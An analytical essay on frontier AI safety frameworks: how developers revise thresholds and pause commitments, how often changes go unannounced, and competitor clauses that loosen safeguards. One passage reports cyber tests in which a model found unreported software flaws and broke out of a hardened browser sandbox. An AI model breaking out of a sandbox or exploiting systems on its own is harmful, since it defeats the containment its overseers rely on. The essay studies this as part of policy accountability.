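# Changing AI Safety Frameworks Instead of Violating Them

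## What a safety framework is and what counts as violating it

A safety framework is a policy that sets out how a developer of advanced AI models will test its most capable models for catastrophic risk and respond to the results. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the bar for catastrophic harm at the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

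The developer writes its safety framework, tests its own models against it, judges whether it has complied, and can change the wording later. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), most such risk management was still voluntary in February 2026, although a few jurisdictions had begun to write parts of it into law.

### What a framework contains

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, surveys twelve frameworks and lists nine recurring elements. The central one is the capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a model requires stricter safeguards. The rest concern testing, safeguards, conditions for halting deployment or development, oversight, and how the developer will update the policy. Nine of the twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds, eight contain conditions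 for halting development, and all twelve contain a provision for updating the text.

The most common thresholds concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Some are qualitative, such as OpenAI's levels for biology. A model reaches "High" if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, and "Critical" if, among other things, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. Others include numbers. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's models would cross the threshold for automated research if, for example, they could replace its entire research and engineering staff at no more than five times the cost.

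Developers test for such abilities indirectly. A true test of the biology threshold would have novices try to build and release a weapon with a model's help, so developers use substitutes, such as laboratory tasks with harmless materials or, more often, written questions about biology. A model that fails an easy substitute is probably far from the threshold, but passing doesn't establish that a model has reached it. When Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 of its policy, it reported that its models passed most of the quick biology tests and that even an extensive laboratory trial gave ambiguous results. Whether a model has crossed a threshold is therefore often a matter of the developer's judgment.

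The safeguards fall into two groups. Deployment safeguards keep users from getting dangerous help from the model, for instance by training it to refuse or filtering its answers. Security safeguards protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because anyone who steals them can remove the refusals.

People inside the company make the decisions. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees those decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The officer also decides what the policy means, receives reports of possible noncompliance and, with the chief executive, proposes changes to the policy. The board approves those changes in consultation with the Long-Term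 Benefit Trust, a separate governance body. Anthropic also promises a roughly annual outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. Few companies promise as much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, and the median score for having a dedicated risk executive was zero.

Frameworks vary in how tightly they bind developers. In *Silent Revision*, a study of how frameworks change between versions, Zhu (2026) counts any statement that commits a developer to a practice, at any strength from "must" down to "may". Stelling and colleagues found that most developers use phrases like "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development. Anthropic describes the goals in its safety roadmap, a companion document to its policy, as public goals and "not hard commitments". Coggins,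 Saeri and colleagues (2025) go further in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, arguing that OpenAI's text guarantees no safeguards. That seems hard to reconcile with the unqualified instructions to halt development in OpenAI's table of thresholds, but it is more plausible given that OpenAI's leadership may reject its safety group's recommendations.

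### One commitment from trigger to consequence

Many of these rules are if-then commitments. If a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development until they are. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). The idea appeals partly because people who disagree about how soon dangerous models will arrive can still agree on what should happen if they do.

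OpenAI's rule on cyberattacks is a recent example of such a commitment. The "if" part is the Critical threshold, which a model crosses if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. The "then" part is that OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

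On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level of ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It introduced stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of Astra as an autonomous agent. It also paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new controls, but continued other development.

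In further testing, Astra scored 100% on a benchmark for turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it assembled 20 more recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. While working on these, Astra discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer. Based on these tests, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) on September 1 that the model met the Critical threshold. The company said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks and now judged its safeguards sufficient. It released the model two days later (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

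An outsider cannot easily tell whether OpenAI kept its rule. The rule was to halt further development, and OpenAI halted only some of it. But in early August the company had concluded only that Astra might be over the threshold. The rule also requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard, so no halt was due if the standard was ready by the time OpenAI concluded that Astra was over the threshold. OpenAI itself wrote the threshold, interpreted the test results, set the standard and decided that the standard had been met.

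### How the practice began

METR introduced the concept of a safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one in September of that year. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, the first version specified which safeguards each level of capability required. Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. It hoped that competitors would copy the idea and that laws might eventually build on it.

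OpenAI published its framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed. The early frameworks varied in strictness. OpenAI and Anthropic tied particular safeguards to particular levels, while Google DeepMind at first planned to choose safeguards case by case. In May 2024, sixteen companies pledged at a summit in Seoul to publish such frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks against criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%.

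It was reasonable to expect revisions from the start, because the frameworks deal with abilities that models did not have when the companies wrote them. Anthropic left its higher safety levels largely undefined in 2023 because it could not yet say what they should require, and it has always described the policy as a living document.

### Errors and violations

The standard vocabulary for rule-breaking in dangerous work comes from the British psychologist James Reason, who became interested in the subject after the 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant. In *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, a chapter of his book *The Human Contribution*, Reason says the Chernobyl operators committed both errors and violations. They let the reactor's power fall further than they intended, which was an error. Then they switched off one safety system after another so that engineers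 could repeat an electrical test. These acts were violations because the operators meant to depart from the safety procedures, though they did not mean to cause an accident. HSE, the British workplace safety regulator, also defines errors as unintended and violations as deliberate.

James Reason did not think violations are always wrong. When the Piper Alpha oil platform caught fire in 1988, the emergency procedure sent workers to an area in the path of a later fireball, and most of those who obeyed it died. Some divers ignored the instruction, climbed down to the sea and lived. When a rule is bad, someone ought to change it.

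In Reason's account, the people bound by a safety rule usually did not write it. British Rail's rule book prohibited shunters, the workers who couple wagons, from standing between wagons while an engine pushed them together. Some couplings were so short that a shunter could attach them only by standing there, and in the railway's last years an unacceptable number of shunters died each year between the buffers. A shunter faced with a short coupling could break the rule or leave the wagons uncoupled. British Rail amended the rule book every six months, but shunters could not amend it themselves. Workers do sometimes write their own informal procedures, and 56% of operators in one petrochemical survey used them, but the official procedures remained in force. An AI developer both writes its safety framework and is bound by it, so it can amend a rule instead of breaking it.

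Reason also observed that after an accident, the people who write procedures usually prohibit the actions that contributed to it, so the range of permitted actions shrinks as a technology matures. A framework that a company writes for itself has no built-in pressure toward stricter amendments.

The second feature is that a violation need not break a written rule. In *Human Error* (1990), Reason defined a violation, in substance, as a deliberate departure, not necessarily a blameworthy one, from the practices that designers, managers and regulators consider necessary to keep a hazardous system safe. Written rules record some of those practices, and perhaps not all of them. At Chernobyl, the plan for the electrical test called for disconnecting the emergency core cooling system, and Reason still counted the disconnection as a violation. The comparison with AI developers is limited because the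 test plan had not repealed the plant's operating procedures, whereas a developer that amends its framework replaces the rule itself.

### What a developer can do when it cannot meet its own rule

Suppose that a model reaches a threshold and the developer cannot put the required safeguards in place, or does not want to bear the cost. It can:

- comply after all, at whatever cost in money and time
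- stop training, or hold back the release, until the safeguards are ready
- breach the requirement openly
- breach it quietly
- reinterpret the text so that the requirement does not apply
- use an exception that the text already contains
- amend the text

Anthropic complied in May 2025, when it activated the stricter safeguards it calls ASL-3, which are aimed mainly at chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI's delays to Astra were a partial stop. A developer that openly breaches a requirement invites criticism and, in California, risks a fine, though Stelling and colleagues note that the law is still unclear about what would count as a violation. A developer that breaches one quietly avoids both for as long as nobody outside finds out. Anthropic lets staff report suspected noncompliance anonymously and promises to tell its board promptly if it confirms a report that involves a material safety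 risk, but it says only that it "may" tell the public.

A company can reinterpret its framework only where the wording is loose. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. The blog Control Plane Labs reported that OpenAI had not implemented the safeguards against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) that its framework specified, and that the company called the wording "ambiguous". That claim has some basis. The framework's table requires these safeguards for large-scale internal use of a model at this level, with no further condition, but the risk description beside it refers to models that can also work autonomously for long periods, so a reader could take the requirement to cover only those. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, by the Midas Project, a campaign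 group that tracks changes to company policies, lists the release under "Evading the rules".

An exception gives a developer a stronger defense against the charge of violating its framework, because the developer wrote it in advance. In its 2024 framework, Google DeepMind said that if a model reached a warning level before safeguards were ready, the company would put deployment or development on hold "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests. It could therefore comply with the framework without pausing.

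A developer can amend its framework even when the text is clear and has no exception. If it breaks a rule, critics can point to the gap between what it promised and what it did, but if it changes the rule first, its conduct matches the text when it acts. Only people inside the company, or in bodies it set up, have to approve the change. Some changes will be sensible corrections to rules that turned out badly, but Stelling and colleagues warn that outsiders cannot easily tell these from a retreat from the developer's commitments without a record of the changes and the reasons for them.

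Developers do use this option on the commitments that would restrict them most. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported in July that, according to reviewers who grade AI companies on safety, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger levels. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts", a complaint about changing a rule rather than breaking one. If a developer can always amend a requirement before having to meet it, can the developer violate that requirement at all?

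## How frameworks are revised and which commitments have weakened

Seven of the twelve developers with published safety frameworks have revised them at least once. Anthropic has revised its framework eight times since 2023, xAI four times, Google DeepMind three times, and OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Naver once each. A developer that amends a commitment before having to meet it may never break its own rules, but outsiders can still judge the amendment if they can see what changed and whether the change weakened or strengthened the commitment.

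### Who approves a change and how the public learns of it

When its board approves a change to the policy, Anthropic has promised to publish the new version on or before the day it takes effect and to record the differences in a change log. It promises no advance notice, so the public may first see a change on the day it applies. The board consults the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no stated veto over changes, although Anthropic needs the Trust's approval when choosing outside reviewers for its risk reports.

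The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies on safety, recommends that OpenAI end its leadership's power to overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group. Google DeepMind's framework has become less specific about who makes decisions, replacing the three internal councils named in version 2.0 with an "appropriate governance function" in version 3.0. According to the index, it remains unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of executives.

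Zhu sorted all 19 revisions by how the developer told readers what had changed:

- a redline, which is a copy of the document with every change from the previous version marked (five revisions, all by Anthropic)
- an itemized list, usually a changelog inside the framework (six revisions)
- a narrative, typically a blog post announcing the new version (four revisions)
- nothing at all (four revisions, all by xAI)

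A small revision by Anthropic shows why it matters how a company reports its changes. In April 2026 Anthropic described version 3.1 of its policy as two minor updates that did not significantly change the substance, along with smaller edits for style and clarity. Zhu compared the old and new texts and found that 56 commitments had stayed the same, four had become weaker and one was new. Anthropic marked all five changes in its redline. In its written notes, it left out a change to which earlier models it compares an internal model with when deciding whether a risk report must cover that model. It mentioned another change without saying whether the commitment had become stronger or weaker.

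Redlines don't distinguish important edits from trivial ones. Six of the 15 marked passages in version 3.1 were editorial, and readers had to work out for themselves which of the others mattered. Anthropic published no redline for version 3.0, its largest revision.

Anthropic also records changes in several places. The policy has a change log, and the company's website has a version history. The August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report, and *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the old wording of safety goals that the company has completed or meaningfully modified. For those goals, Anthropic says it will "strive to avoid" lowering its ambitions simply because it cannot meet them, but its procedure for changing the policy contains no similar promise.

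Anthropic also has a changelog for its compliance framework, a separate document describing the practices it says meet legal requirements. The changelog lists four versions, but Anthropic has removed the first three from the site that hosts the document, so readers cannot check the reported changes against the earlier texts.

Developers have also replaced framework files without changing the version number. Zhu found nine such replacements, by seven developers. Most fixed typing errors, links or formatting, but one by Meta in March 2025 altered commitments. Meta's framework had covered models that "match or exceed" the abilities of the most advanced ones, and the replacement deleted "match or". It also reworded the condition under which Meta would withhold a model. Both files were called "version 1.1", so people who downloaded the framework a few weeks apart could have copies with different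 commitments.

### How Zhu measured silent changes

In a study published in September 2026, Zhu examined how much of a revision a reader would learn about from the developer's own account of it. The study covers every public version of the twelve developers' frameworks that Zhu could retrieve and traces individual commitments through twelve pairs of consecutive versions.

For each pair, the coder lists the commitments in the earlier version and looks for the passage in the later version on the same subject. The coder then records whether each commitment stayed the same, became stronger, became weaker, disappeared, or moved to another document or a non-binding section. Finally, the coder searches the later version for commitments that have no counterpart in the earlier one. The twelve pairs produced 710 rows.

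A change is material if it alters any of six things: what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how strongly it binds, what the developer will disclose, or what follows from a result. Replacing "will" with "may" is material, but rephrasing a sentence at the same strength is not. Dropping an item from a list introduced by "including" is material because the list defines what the rule covers, whereas a list introduced by "for example" only illustrates it. If a commitment becomes stronger in one respect and weaker in another, Zhu counts it as weakened.

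The coder then compares each material change with the developer's account. A change is announced if a reader would learn from the account that this commitment, or a clearly identified group containing it, had moved in this direction. It is partially announced if the account identifies the commitment or group but not the direction or substance of the change. Microsoft, for example, used to promise to discuss possible improvements to its framework every six months and now promises to do so at least every twelve. Its changelog describes this as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". A reader would not learn from this that the discussions had become less frequent. A change is silent if the account does not refer to it.

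These codes give two versions of the silent revision rate:

- strict rate = (silent changes + partially announced changes) ÷ all material changes
- lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

OpenAI's April 2025 revision made 42 material changes. The company announced 18 of them and did not announce 10. It partially announced the other 14, telling readers roughly where to look but not what had changed. The strict rate, which counts partially announced changes as unannounced, is 57% (24 of 42). The lenient rate, which counts only the changes OpenAI did not announce at all, is 24% (10 of 42).

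### How much developers leave out

The table below shows Zhu's results for the twelve pairs. Material changes include new commitments, but the last column covers only existing commitments that changed, and it counts removed and relocated commitments as weakened.

| Revision | Account | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate | Share weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | itemized | 79 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
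| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | narrative | 86 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | itemized | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | narrative | 32 | 75% | 41% | 74% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | itemized | 27 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | itemized | 81 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
| Microsoft 1 to February 2026 | itemized | 21 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | narrative | 24 | 71% | 25% | 73% |
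| xAI February 10 to 20, 2025 | none | 1 | – | – | 100% |
| xAI February to August 2025 | none | 34 | – | – | 63% |
| xAI August to December 2025 | none | 9 | – | – | 25% |
| xAI December 2025 to June 2026 | none | 44 | – | – | 71% |

Across the eight revisions that came with an account, 64% of material changes were silent on the strict reading and 30% on the lenient one. These figures exclude xAI, which has no account to compare with the text. If xAI's 88 changes counted as silent, the rates would rise to 71% and 43%. When Zhu counted changed sections instead of changed commitments, the rates fell to 49% and 20%, because a developer that mentioned any one change in a section got credit for the whole section.

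Longer explanations did not reliably inform readers better. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 runs to more than 14,000 words but, by a strict count, omits 67% of the changes. Google DeepMind's list for version 3.1 has only 358 words and omits 48%, though it had far fewer changes to cover. Overall, itemized lists omitted somewhat less than narratives (61% against 70%), but with only eight revisions, that gap could be due to chance. Accounts with more separate items also tended to omit less. That pattern nearly disappears when the number of items is divided by the number of changes, so it is weak evidence that itemizing helps.

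Of the 306 existing commitments that changed materially, 230 (75%) were weakened, removed or relocated. Zhu's rule for mixed changes raises this share slightly, and without those changes it is 70%. The figure also leaves out 173 new commitments. If they are included, these 230 make up just under half of all material changes. Meta's revision alone added 57 commitments, more than the 49 in its earlier version. The counts also give every commitment equal weight, so a promise to pause development counts as much as a promise to hold a regular discussion.

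The 75% figure is therefore good evidence that developers tend to loosen existing commitments when they revise them, but it is not evidence that frameworks have become weaker overall, because a developer could loosen several minor commitments while adding an important one.

### Whether developers hide the weakenings

On the strict reading, which counts partially announced changes as silent, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient reading, which counts only changes that developers left entirely unmentioned, the rates are nearly equal, at 33% and 30%. The gap is wider on the strict reading because developers partially announced 37% of weakenings but only 22% of strengthenings.

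Developers who strengthened a commitment were more likely to make the direction of the change clear, while those who weakened one more often mentioned only the general area. Someone who reads only the developer's account of the changes will therefore get too favorable a picture, but comparing the old and new texts in the areas it mentions will reveal weakenings about as easily as strengthenings.

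Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's safety framework strengthened ten existing commitments and weakened six, making it one of the few revisions that strengthened more commitments than it weakened. The company clearly announced eight of the ten changes that strengthened commitments and none of the six that weakened them.

Weakenings were more often silent than strengthenings in seven of the eight revisions, and the reverse was true in Anthropic's first revision. The headline percentages make this pattern across developers look more certain than it is. Zhu's significance test treats every change as independent, although changes in the same revision share an author and an announcement. Several of the comparisons also rest on very few cases. For example, OpenAI strengthened only two existing commitments, and Anthropic's version 3.0 strengthened four.

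The results also depend heavily on how the coder interprets vague announcements. A Claude model did the first round of coding, and Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 rows individually and spot-checked 45 of the rest. Three further runs by the same model often differed from the reviewed codes on whether a developer had partially announced a change, so Zhu re-examined 249 disputed rows. This and a further check lowered the lenient rate from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The claim that developers fail to announce most changes clearly is therefore much more reliable than any estimate of how many they omit altogether.

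Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 rows. They agreed closely with Zhu about whether commitments had become weaker or stronger. Their agreement about whether the developer had announced a change was below the level usually required for even tentative conclusions. All these models come from Anthropic, one of the companies under study, and Zhu was the only human who coded the changes. Zhu also wrote the coding rules and holds the hypothesis they test, so a second human coder would be a valuable check.

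Even a perfect measurement showing that weakenings are less visible than strengthenings would not establish that developers hide weakenings on purpose. Zhu considers two explanations from the sociology of organizations. The first, from Diane Vaughan's study of the *Challenger* disaster, is that specialists in a large organization see only their own part of the work, so the people who write a changelog record the changes they had in mind and miss others. This would explain gaps in the changelog, but not why weakenings would be less visible than strengthenings. The second is that organizations present themselves to outsiders more favorably than their conduct supports, which would explain the difference.

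Zhu thinks the results fit the second explanation better, but accepts that staff may simply be enthusiastic about the new measures they designed. The lenient figures support this caution, because developers left out weakenings altogether hardly more often than strengthenings, and a company that wanted to conceal its weakenings would presumably leave them out.

### What the weakened commitments look like

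Some revisions make it harder to tell when a threshold has been crossed. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework set a threshold for a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development, with progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". The version 3.0 threshold requires that the model "has been used" in this way and that progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Google DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions of capability levels, so Zhu codes the change as partially announced.

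The removal of "2x" has drawn the most attention, but the other edits matter more. The "2x" was only an example, and under Zhu's own rules a change to an example is not material if the rule stays the same. Removing the years 2020 to 2024 makes it unclear what rate of progress to compare with. Without the word "can", a model that is able to accelerate research no longer meets the definition until someone has used it to do so. This substantially loosens a threshold meant to trigger safeguards in advance.

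xAI removed a number altogether. Until June 2026 its condition for deploying a model included a dishonesty rate below one in two on MASK, a test of whether models lie. That was a lenient standard, but anyone with the test results could check it. The new version refers instead to risk acceptance criteria with "a margin of security", and leaves it to a judgment whether the risk is acceptable. In an earlier revision, in August 2025, xAI weakened a commitment to have outside testers try to break its safeguards by changing who had to do the testing. Since xAI published no account of any of its revisions, readers could discover these changes only by comparing the documents themselves.

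OpenAI also reduced the role of outsiders. In the beta version of its framework, from December 2023, it said it would "continue to enable external research and government access" for model releases, so that more people could test them. The April 2025 version has only a clause that leaves third-party evaluation to OpenAI's discretion. None of the twelve items in OpenAI's changelog mentions this change or a new footnote under which models derived from one below the High threshold, for instance by fine-tuning, will ordinarily need no additional safety measures. The footnote may be sensible in many cases, since a smaller copy of a harmless model is usually harmless too, but fine-tuning can add abilities.

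Meta's best-known change is different because the company announced it. Its 2025 framework had the heading "Do not release" for models that reached its high-risk threshold. In April 2026 Meta changed this to "Deploy with mitigations" and listed the change in those words in its changelog. The rules beneath the two headings differ less than the headings do. The old text already required staff to reduce the risk to a moderate level, and the new text still forbids external deployment unless Meta has strong evidence that its safeguards can withstand attack and bring the risk down that far. In practice, much depends on who decides whether the evidence is strong enough. Zhu records the change as mixed, which the coding rule counts as a weakening.

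Companies also drop some commitments without replacing them and move others to different documents. In version 3.0, Anthropic dropped a commitment to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards than its baseline, and did not mention the list in its account of the revision. It also moved its commitments on security audits into its compliance framework without telling readers. The earlier policy had called for independent validation of its risk assessments, audits of a sample of its controls, and regular tests by well-known outside experts. The compliance framework says more generally that Anthropic regularly tests its security controls and has them independently reviewed. Someone who read only the new policy might wrongly conclude that Anthropic had abandoned outside review, and even someone who found the passage in the compliance framework might not notice how much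 detail had been removed.

Some of the most consequential weakenings were disclosed openly, so better disclosure would have made little difference to them. Anthropic explained at length why version 3.0 of its framework no longer contained a unilateral commitment to pause, and OpenAI listed its new competitor clause in its changelog.

### How outside reviewers judge the changes

Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders can see from an announcement that a commitment has changed, but they also need the developer's reasons to judge whether the change was justified. The researchers scored twelve frameworks on every criterion, giving a quotation and an explanation for each of the 780 judgments. The median framework scored 18%. A developer that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%. The scores measure what developers have written down, so a company's actual practice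 could be better or worse.

One of Anthropic's early amendments shows how giving reasons helps outsiders assess a change. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy in October 2024, it reported that it had finished one round of tests three days after the required three-month interval. It then extended the interval to six months. Anthropic was relaxing a deadline it had missed, but it disclosed the delay and explained that rushed testing was less likely to reveal what a model could do. Outsiders might accept that argument and still ask whether six months was too long for models that were improving quickly.

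Stelling and colleagues identify another obstacle in the frameworks themselves. Companies in industries such as aviation and nuclear power can state their risk tolerance, the greatest probability and severity of harm they will accept. All twelve AI developers scored below 25% on defining such a tolerance, and many rely on words like "severe" and "acceptable" without a way to measure them. When a developer replaces a safeguard, outsiders therefore have no fixed limit for checking whether the new one still keeps the risk low enough.

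Public criticism of the revisions grew in July 2026. WBUR's public radio item *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported that a third-party review, the Future of Life Institute's index, had found leading companies backing away from safety measures. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI and other technologies. The Axios report published the same day was also based on the index.

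For the index, the institute collected public evidence up to June 3, 2026, and sent the nine companies a survey, which five completed. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance, using 37 indicators. Each expert graded only the areas in their own field and could decide how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades and kept the individual grades confidential. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. For their safety frameworks alone, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-.

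The reviewers argued that these four companies had "undermined safety frameworks across the board" by retreating from their pause commitments. The Future of Life Institute recommended that Anthropic and Google DeepMind reverse the changes.

This is a judgment by a small panel, and Axios noted that several of its members are prominent advocates of stronger action on AI risk. The index is also not fully independent of the study by Stelling and colleagues, because its section on frameworks uses indicators and evidence from SaferAI, the nonprofit where they did the study, although the institute's own panel did the grading. Still, the index's conclusion about pause commitments agrees with what Zhu found by comparing versions of Anthropic's policy.

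WBUR reported that the companies had "quietly backed away" from safety protocols, which describes OpenAI's dropped promise of external access better than the changes to the pause commitments. Anthropic defended its change publicly, and Meta listed its own in a changelog. Some companies also said they weakened their pledges to pause because their competitors might not stop.

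## Clauses that loosen requirements when a competitor releases first

Some frameworks contain a competitor clause, which lets a developer loosen its own requirements because of what another developer has released or is about to release. These clauses are based on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists. If a rival already offers a model that can help people make biological weapons, and does little to prevent misuse, a second model with the same ability may make the world only slightly more dangerous.

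A framework with such a clause already permits the developer to loosen its requirements, so using the clause neither violates nor amends the framework. The developer amended the framework earlier, when it added the clause. Zhu therefore codes both OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's clauses as weakenings, even though adding a clause does not by itself lower any safeguard.

Outsiders can also compare an amended framework with the previous version. Using a clause doesn't change the text, so a study like Zhu's would not detect it. Outsiders learn of it only if the developer tells them or someone leaks it.

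### What each clause permits

Anthropic wrote the earliest and narrowest clause. Its 2023 policy allowed the company to loosen its requirements substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it would probably cause a global catastrophe if not stopped. Anthropic would do so only in consultation with governments.

Version 2 of the policy, from October 2024, had a footnote with a much broader clause that covered ordinary competitors, whereas the example in 2023 had been a reckless state. Anthropic might lower its own required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, and so posed a serious risk to the world, because the risk Anthropic added would be small. It would then acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including from its own models, and press the US government to regulate.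 Version 3 applies similar reasoning to pausing, and Anthropic now plans to delay development only when it is in the lead.

OpenAI added its clause in April 2025, as section 4.3 of its framework. It applies if another frontier developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI may then adjust the safeguards it requires in that area of capability, on four conditions:

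- it has rigorously confirmed that this has happened
- it assesses that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- it publicly acknowledges the adjustment
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to validate this

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), version 3.0, has a provision that is looser in form, with no separate trigger. When the company decides whether a model that has reached a threshold for misuse is safe enough to deploy, it considers, among other things, the capabilities and safeguards of other publicly available models. If those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, the company reasons, "the marginal risk added by our release is likely low". Version 2.0 contained no such provision.

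The same framework also gives a slightly different example, in which the rival model's safeguards are less effective than those of the Google model under review. This implies that Google's model would remain better protected, but the company does not make that a condition. For security, Google may accept less than its recommended level if it judges the protection adequate, for instance because the protection matches or exceeds that of similar models. Google DeepMind may therefore match a rival's level of protection, which OpenAI has to exceed.

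The security rule also covers models that could automate AI research, but Google DeepMind does not list competitors' safeguards among the deployment considerations for those models. A plausible reason is that an attacker who can already use a rival's model gains little from a second one, whereas a model that speeds up research inside Google adds to whatever acceleration is happening elsewhere.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, keeps the provision and also applies it to a new, lower set of thresholds. Version 3.0 introduced its grounds for accepting a risk with "if, for example", which left room for other grounds. Version 3.1 tightens this slightly by dropping "for example".

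| Clause | Trigger | Main conditions | Who decides | Public notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1 | extreme emergency, such as a reckless rogue state | AI would help in the defense | Anthropic, in consultation with governments | computing power used, as far as possible |
| Anthropic, version 2 | a developer passes or nears a threshold without equivalent safeguards | the risk Anthropic adds is small; it presses for regulation | Anthropic | acknowledges the overall risk |
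| OpenAI, version 2 | a developer develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | no meaningful increase in overall risk; safeguards stay more protective than the other developer's | OpenAI's leadership | acknowledges the adjustment |
| Google DeepMind, versions 3.0 and 3.1 | none; part of ordinary decisions about misuse | remaining risk is acceptable | an internal governance body | none |

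Other developers instead define their thresholds by comparison with what is already available. Under Amazon's 2025 framework, a model crosses the threshold for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons only if it gives material help beyond what other public research or tools provide. Meta's 2025 framework applied a test of whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, and Microsoft's took into account how much a model added to existing tools, including models that anyone can download. These thresholds can have a similar effect to a strict competitor clause, because the baseline rises as rivals release stronger models, and a new model may never reach the threshold. OpenAI's High threshold for biology avoids this problem by comparing a model with the tools available in 2021.

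OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its compliance framework from May 2026, commits the company not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further measures reduce it sufficiently. Its rules for accepting risk make no exception for what competitors have done. But OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, so the compliance framework did not replace the Preparedness Framework's clause. If OpenAI used the clause, it would presumably still have to find the remaining risk acceptable under the compliance framework, but this is a limited check because OpenAI makes that judgment too.

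### How much OpenAI's conditions demand

OpenAI's clause is the most detailed of the four, so it is the best test of whether conditions written in advance can keep such an exception narrow.

OpenAI itself confirms that the clause's trigger has occurred. It does not promise to consult anyone outside the company, though an outside body could check, and it does not say what would make a confirmation rigorous. Confirmation would be easiest for a released model because OpenAI could test it. The clause also covers systems that a rival has developed but not released, which OpenAI would have to judge from leaks, public statements or intelligence.

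OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the blog post that introduced the revision, describes a stricter condition than the framework itself. The post mentions only a rival that "releases" a high-risk system, and it states that OpenAI would confirm "that the risk landscape has actually changed". The framework requires OpenAI to confirm only that "such a scenario" has occurred, which most naturally means that a rival has built or released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. The framework says that this "could" increase the world's risk, so OpenAI may not have to confirm the increase itself.

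The rival's model does not have to be as dangerous as OpenAI's. A rival's High system satisfies the trigger, and OpenAI may then adjust its safeguards "in that capability area", a phrase that does not exclude safeguards for its own Critical models. The main obstacle would then be the condition that overall risk must not meaningfully increase. OpenAI also assesses whether this condition is met, and it does not define "meaningfully".

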